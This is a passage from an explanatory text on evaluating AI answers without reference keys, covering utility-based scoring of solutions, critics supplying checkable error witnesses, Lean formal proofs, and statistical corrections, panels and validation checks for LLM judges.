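Instead of asking a model whether a solution is right, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, test whether it is useful. They show the model a problem and a candidate solution, then ask it to solve a related problem whose answer is known. The model makes many attempts, and the candidate's score is

utility = correct attempts at related problems / all attempts at related problems

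In one example, the problem is to find a number associated with a symmetry group called D8. A correct solution shows that the number equals the count of certain subsets of the group, called left cells, and gives 11,504. A wrong solution starts the same way but treats left cells as another kind of object and gives 170. One of the related problems is to find the corresponding number for a group called E7. The correct solution shows a model what to count, while the wrong one may lead it to repeat the mistake.

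The researchers tested the method on research-level problems written by mathematics faculty. Each original problem had an expert's solution and nine from language models, four right and five wrong. They compared the method with LLM judges that scored every solution 64 times, to match its compute. With GPT-OSS-120B, the top-ranked solution was right 67% of the time with the judge and 76% with the method, and AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.80. With Qwen3-235B, AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71.

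The advantage was clearest on problems the model could rarely solve, where the judge's scores for right and wrong solutions moved much closer together while the utility scores stayed further apart. The researchers also examined 112 wrong solutions that the judge had scored above average and the new method below average. Of these, 80 skipped steps that a reader would need to reconstruct the argument. A judge can overlook such gaps if the text reads well, but a model has to fill them to reuse the solution's method. The 112 cases provide no evidence about the new method's mistakes, because the researchers chose only cases in which it did better.

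A wrong solution can also be more useful than a correct one. A solution with the right method and one arithmetic slip could still show the model how to solve the related problem, while a correct solution that gives only the final number might not help at all.

The related problems must have known answers and suitable difficulty. The model will solve problems that are too easy and fail those that are too hard, whatever it has read. On a set of easier competition problems, the solution GPT-OSS-20B ranked highest was right 94% of the time when the model acted as an ordinary judge and 86% of the time with the new method. The method has not yet been tested on open problems, where writing good related problems may require an expert.

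### Asking critics for a witness

A judge that can't confirm that a whole answer is correct may still be able to confirm a specific error in it. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) ask critics to supply a witness, which is evidence of an error that can be checked from a short excerpt of the answer. A witness might be a counterexample to one step of a proof or a test that a program fails. A verifier with limited time then upholds the criticism, rejects it or leaves it unresolved.

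The guarantee covers only rejected answers. If the verifier never upholds a bad witness, every answer it rejects is wrong. But a better critic might still refute an answer that survives. In practice, verifiers can make mistakes, so a rejected answer may be correct.

To test the idea, the researchers had eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each write a question and an answer in 44 areas of mathematics. The other seven models tried to refute the answer, and the researchers dropped the question if any of them succeeded. The seven then answered the remaining questions themselves, and the model that wrote the question looked for errors in their answers. The model criticizing an answer and the model defending it could debate for up to five turns each, and then the six uninvolved models voted. People spent about 90 hours deciding the cases where the vote was not unanimous.

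Weak models were good verifiers. Replacing the human adjudicators with a single model, even GPT-3.5, left the final ranking of models almost the same, with a correlation of at least 0.98. Finding errors also seemed easier than avoiding them. With GPT-5.4's judgments used as ground truth, the models' answers were correct 16–99% of the time, while their critiques were correct 88–96% of the time.

To estimate how many errors the critics missed, Marro and colleagues looked for surviving answers that contradicted each other, since at least one answer in each such pair must be wrong. They found 160 contradictions in 3,779 pairs, or 4.2%. The rate was 14–18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of leading models. They take this as a sign that critics will miss fewer errors as models improve. But two models that give the same wrong answer do not contradict each other, and Kim and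 colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes.

The questions in this test had no official answer key, but they had been answered. The model that wrote each question had also proposed an answer that nobody could refute. The approach works best where errors leave evidence that is easy to check. It could help with invented citations, since a critic can name the suspicious reference and a verifier can look it up. It would help less with the Swedish road, where the evidence of an error would be an earlier road that perhaps nobody documented.

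### Formal proofs

In mathematics, a computer can check an entire proof if someone writes the theorem and every step in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel verifies that each step follows from the rules. The kernel does not interpret ordinary prose, so a persuasive explanation can't influence it. A formal proof therefore provides external grounding without a reference answer.

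On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said that many of the proofs came with Lean versions and that more would follow. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean in mathematics, reports that about 45% of the papers had Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three papers, none with Lean code, because of a sign error.

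Lean code does not by itself show that a paper's main result is correct. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem posed in 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more than this, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it proved the conjecture.

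Even when the code does include the main theorem, it may state it wrongly. The post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel would reject any proof of that statement. A more dangerous mistake would be to include an assumption that no numbers satisfy. The statement would then be trivially true, and the kernel would accept a proof of it that did not establish Fermat's theorem.

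A statement can also depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most difficult ones. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written Lean versions of research papers, comes with a similar warning that the kernel has checked the proofs, but people still need to check that the formal statements match the originals.

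Someone also has to run the check. The post's author ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines of Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, and needed a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean's kernel can also contain errors, and its developers reported one in August 2026.

People may also have a formal proof of a result without understanding why it is true. A 2026 proof answers a question from 1947 about whether the six-dimensional sphere has a certain geometric structure. Liu describes the proof as a 108-page manuscript that Claude wrote under a mathematician's direction. Quanta Magazine reports that a formal version has made mathematicians confident in the result, but that they have only begun to understand the argument and how it relates to the formal proof.

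If an answer to a mathematical question in UQ came with a formal proof, a judge would only have to decide whether the formal statement matches the original question. That can still be difficult, and no reference exists for it either, but the judge would no longer have to find a mistake hidden in a long argument.

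## Can scores from an unreliable judge be corrected?

A judge's total score can be corrected even when its individual verdicts can't, if someone has measured how often it errs on the kind of answers being scored. The corrected score is very imprecise when the judge is weak. The correction can make the score worse if the judge's error rates on the answers people labelled differ from its error rates on the answers being scored.

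### Working back from the reported score

The identity introduced earlier gives the accuracy a judge reports in terms of the true accuracy and the judge's two error rates. Solving it for the true accuracy gives

true accuracy = (reported accuracy − false acceptance rate) / (1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges.

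In the perovskite study, Qwen3-8B judged answers without evidence and reported an accuracy of 62.1%. It accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 22.4% of the right ones, so the corrected accuracy is

(0.621 − 0.580) / (0.776 − 0.580) = 0.041 / 0.196 ≈ 0.21

The true figure was 20.4%. This close match doesn't test the formula, because Han and colleagues measured the error rates on the same answers, so the two figures could differ only through rounding. Normally a developer has to estimate the error rates from a labelled sample, and small errors in those estimates can change the corrected accuracy a lot. If the developer measured the false acceptance rate as 56% instead of 58%, the corrected accuracy would be 28%, and at 60% it would be 12%. Dividing by 0.196 also multiplies any error in the reported score by about five.

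Lee and colleagues also derive the uncertainty. When the judge has graded a very large number of answers, the standard error of the corrected accuracy is approximately

√[(1 − a)² × F(1 − F)/w + a² × R(1 − R)/c] / (1 − R − F)

Here, a is the true accuracy, F and R are the false acceptance and false rejection rates, and w and c are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the labelled sample. With 100 wrong and 100 correct answers, the margin of error for Qwen3-8B would be about 40 points. If a developer instead ignored the judge, labelled 200 randomly chosen answers and reported the share that were correct, the margin would be about 6 points.

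With a better judge, correcting the judge's score can beat simple human labelling. Lee and colleagues' result implies that, if the judge's two error rates are equal, they must be below about 15%. Just below that threshold, correction is better only for systems that are right about half the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons.

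### When the error rates shift

The formula still works if the labelled sample has a different share of correct answers from the set being scored, but it fails if the judge's error rates differ between the two.

Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of the wrong answers from the perovskite system that used only memory. That system was right 4.2% of the time, so its reported score must have been between 87% and 92%, depending on how many of its right answers the judge accepted. Correcting that score with the error rates for all six systems combined gives an accuracy of 150–172%. The developer can at least tell from an accuracy above 100% that something is wrong, but Lee and colleagues' procedure cuts confidence intervals off at 0 and 100%, which could hide the problem.

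A wrong correction is more dangerous when its result looks plausible. Claude Opus 5.5, also judging without evidence, gave the system with database access a score of 66.4%, when its true accuracy was 52.6%. Correcting this score with Opus's combined error rates gives (0.664 − 0.111) / 0.582 = 95%. The correction moves the score further from the true accuracy because Opus accepted a far larger share of this system's wrong answers than the 11.1% it accepted overall.

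Comparisons between models have a further problem. If a developer corrects both scores with the same error rates, the false acceptance rate cancels out of the difference, leaving

corrected gap = reported gap / (1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate)

For any judge that does better than chance, the denominator lies between 0 and 1, so the correction can only widen the reported gap. If the judge has put the wrong model ahead, a shared correction will put it further ahead.

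*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a case in which Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. The correction's denominator was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using separate error rates for each model gave a gap close to zero, but with an interval from −64 to +53 points.

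Checking whether the judge treats both models alike doesn't always prevent this. On mathematics questions, the denominators for the two models did not clearly differ, and the models' true accuracies were within 0.3 points of each other. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

### Voting, vetoes and regression

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to correct for judges that accept too much. The AICET result on 14-model ensembles mentioned earlier comes from this work. Fourteen models each wrote line-by-line feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. All 14 then judged every model's feedback as valid or invalid. The judges saw the assignment, the student's program, the test results and the feedback writer's corrected version of the program.

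Human experts labelled items of feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid. An invalid item might suggest a wrong change or refer to code the student had not written. Depending on the model, 86.5% to 95.4% of the items were valid. Labelling the output of five of these models took about 200 hours of work.

Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid items but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. Since only about 7.6% of the items were invalid, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with the experts 91% of the time, slightly less often than a program that called everything valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid items, 53.5%, but recognised only 83.8% of the valid ones. The grading prompt may have contributed to the leniency, because its worked example spelled out only one feedback item, which was marked valid.

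Jain and colleagues compared each method's estimate of the share of a model's feedback that was valid with the experts' figure. The table shows each method's largest error across models, in percentage points.

| Method | Human labels used | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single judge | None | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | None | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing votes | None | 4.8 |
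| Veto by any 4 of 14 judges, after repair | To choose the number 4 | 2.8 |
| Regression | None | 15.8 |
| Regression | Five models' feedback | 1.2 |

The majority rule required 8 of 14 votes to call an item valid. At first, 9.7% of the votes were missing, mostly because judges had not followed the required format, and each missing vote counted against the feedback. Repairing the format errors fixed most of this problem, but the majority vote was still too lenient and caught only 19.2% of invalid items.

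Majority voting strengthens whichever verdict most judges give, and most judges usually called invalid items "valid". If 14 judges each caught a quarter of the invalid items independently, a majority would catch only about 4% of them. A veto that rejects an item when at least four judges object should do much better, catching 48% of invalid items under the same assumption.

The actual veto caught 30.9%, because the judges tended to miss the same items. If their errors had been independent, less than 2% of the invalid items would have got past every judge, but more than a quarter did. No voting rule can reject those items without rejecting every item.

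The veto's estimates were accurate mainly because its errors cancelled out. In every 1,000 items, about 924 would be valid and 76 invalid. The veto would wrongly reject about 42 of the valid items and wrongly accept about 53 of the invalid ones, so its estimate of the share of valid items would be only about one percentage point too high. If half the items were invalid and the error rates stayed the same, its estimate would be 82% valid instead of 50%. The threshold of four votes that suits this mix of items may therefore not suit another.

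The regression uses the same identity as the correction formula. For each pair of models, it predicts how much of one model's feedback the other should accept:

share accepted = share valid × judge's acceptance rate for valid items + share invalid × judge's acceptance rate for invalid items

With 14 models in both roles, there are 196 observed shares and 42 unknowns. The unknowns are each model's share of valid feedback and its two acceptance rates as a judge. The regression finds the values that best fit the observations while staying close to the experts' figures where those exist. Without human labels, it tends to reproduce the judges' leniency. Labels for one model's feedback reduced the regression's error to about that of the best veto.

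The 1.2-point "largest" error is an average rather than a true worst case. With five labelled models, only one remained for testing, so the figure is that model's error averaged over the six ways of choosing it. Predicting each model's score as the mean of the other five, without a judge, would have been off by only 2.3 points on average, because five of the six scores lie between 92.8% and 95.4%. But this method would have been off by 7 points for GPT-4, which scored 86.5%, whereas the regression's largest error stayed below the best veto's whenever it had at least four labelled models. The judges' verdicts therefore seem most useful for a model whose score differs from the others.

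The regression also assumes that each judge errs at the same rates on every model's output. That may be nearly true when all the models write similar comments on the same programs. It was far from true in the perovskite study, where one system answered from memory and the others retrieved passages or queried a database.

### Combining human labels with judge verdicts

The correction formula uses human labels only to measure the judge. If the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being scored, they also provide a direct estimate of accuracy. Prediction-powered inference starts from that estimate and adjusts it:

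estimated accuracy = share of labelled answers that are correct + λ × (judge's acceptance rate on all answers − its acceptance rate on the labelled ones)

If the judge accepts a larger share of answers overall than in the labelled sample, the sample was probably a little harder than average, and the estimate rises. The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. For a useless judge it is close to zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. In the biology comparison, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, though by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

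*Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) shows that even unlimited verdicts from such a judge reduce the variance of the estimate by at most the squared correlation between the verdicts and the human labels. In the perovskite study, that limit would be about 3% for Qwen3-8B without evidence, so 200 human labels combined with its verdicts would be at most as good as 205 labels alone. For Opus without evidence, the limit would be about 31%, equivalent to 290 labels alone.

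Their own method also restricts its estimates of the judge's error rates to set ranges. Each labelled answer falls into one of four groups, according to whether it is correct and whether the judge accepted it. For each unlabelled answer, only the judge's verdict is known. The method finds the accuracy and the error rates within those ranges that make all these counts most probable. The ranges can come from earlier tests of the judge or from the labelled sample itself.

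The method still needs some human labels, because ranges for the judge's error rates would not be enough on their own. If a developer knew only that Qwen3-8B accepts 50–65% of wrong answers and rejects 15–30% of right ones, its reported score of 62.1% would be consistent with any true accuracy from zero to about 60%.

Its advantage over the best existing methods is modest. On two datasets, one of toxic comments and one of unsafe model replies, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, about as much as adding 10% more labels would. A version that groups items by the judge's confidence and estimates each group separately reduced the error by more than 30% in the best case, when labels were scarce.

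Wrong ranges for the judge's error rates bias the estimate, and more data will not remove that bias. A mistaken range for the false acceptance rate matters most when most answers are wrong, while one for the false rejection rate matters more when most are correct. The theory assumes fixed error rates, so it doesn't fully cover ranges that come from the same labels as the estimate, although Shen and colleagues found that such ranges worked well in their tests.

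### Why more judges add little

Adding judges helps only with the mistakes they don't share. If every judge accepts about 60% of wrong answers, the average of their scores is too high by the same amount no matter how many judges there are.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel contains. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. For a panel of k judges,

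effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between judges' errors]

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. Choosing judges from different companies didn't make their votes independent. The most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a panel of the best judge from each company was worth only 1.9 votes.

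The panel was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised accuracy by only 0.2 points.

People often disagree about these sentence pairs, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. That can't explain the whole result, because the same nine judges were worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with fixed labels. The panel scored 92.7% on RewardBench, while its best member scored 95.5%. A developer still needs labels to find out which member is best.

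Better judges reduce the need for human labels. But Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it grades.

### Validating a judge

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) audited 21 judges on three public benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, raw agreement with people exceeded κ by 34 to 41 points for every judge. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% raw agreement and a κ of 0.51. The average difference was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

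Most of the gap on MT-Bench probably arises because Norman and colleagues' raw agreement leaves out pairs that people called a tie. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but with three possible verdicts and a chance level of one-third, 85% agreement would still give a κ of about 0.78, so chance can't explain most of it. When GPT-4 was first tested on MT-Bench, its agreement fell from 85% to 66% once ties were counted, and 66% gives a κ of 0.49, close to the audit's values. A validation report should therefore state which cases each figure includes.

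The audit gives two further reasons not to rely on one number. First, Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels depend on correctness instead of preference. Second, repeating a test can't reveal a mistake the judge makes every time. Qwen3-8B gave almost identical verdicts when it judged the same pairs again, yet answers in one of the two positions won about 69% of the time.

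Norman and colleagues recommend five checks before using a judge:

1. Report κ or a similar measure alongside raw agreement.
2. Present each pair in both orders and measure any preference for a position.
3. Run the judge at least three times.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on preference and one on correctness.
5. If its verdicts are very stable, make sure that a position preference isn't the reason.

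These checks can rule out some bad judges. But a public benchmark can't show a judge's error rates on a developer's own questions, and the examples above show that using error rates measured on other questions can make corrected scores badly wrong.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether human labels from one task can correct a judge's probabilities on another. Their judges, mostly small models, stated the probability that an answer was correct. Adjusting these probabilities with labels from a different task made them worse in 34% of cases, compared with 9% when the adjustment used just 16 labels from the task itself. The two figures come from different adjustment methods, so the source of the labels may not explain the whole difference. Afrin and Shihab also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee accurate probabilities on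 a new task using labels from an old one, however many unlabelled answers it has.

The safest approach is to label a random sample of the answers actually being graded. For example, a developer could label 100 answers that the judge accepted and 100 that it rejected, then calculate

true accuracy = share accepted × share of accepted answers that are correct + share rejected × share of rejected answers that are correct

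For Qwen3-8B in the perovskite study, this is 0.621 × 0.255 + 0.379 × 0.121 = 0.204. This calculation doesn't divide by a small number, so its margin of error is about 6 points, compared with about 40 for the correction formula with the same number of labels. Unlike the formula, it needs new labels whenever the share of correct answers changes.

Labelling only the answers that judges disagree on would save work but miss the errors they share. In Jain and colleagues' study, all 14 judges accepted the same quarter of the invalid items, and this method would not have found any of them.

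The developer should then report both error rates separately for each system, so comparing two systems requires labels for both. Qwen3-8B's false acceptance rate was 58.0% across all the perovskite systems, but it was 91.3% for the system that used only memory and 72.3% for the one with database access.

Results should also be reported separately for easy and hard questions. One useful split is by whether the judge can answer the question correctly itself, which the developer can check by having it answer the labelled questions before grading them. Measuring a false acceptance rate near 50% to within 10 points takes about 100 wrong answers in each group. If only one answer in ten is wrong, finding that many means labelling about 1,000 randomly chosen answers.
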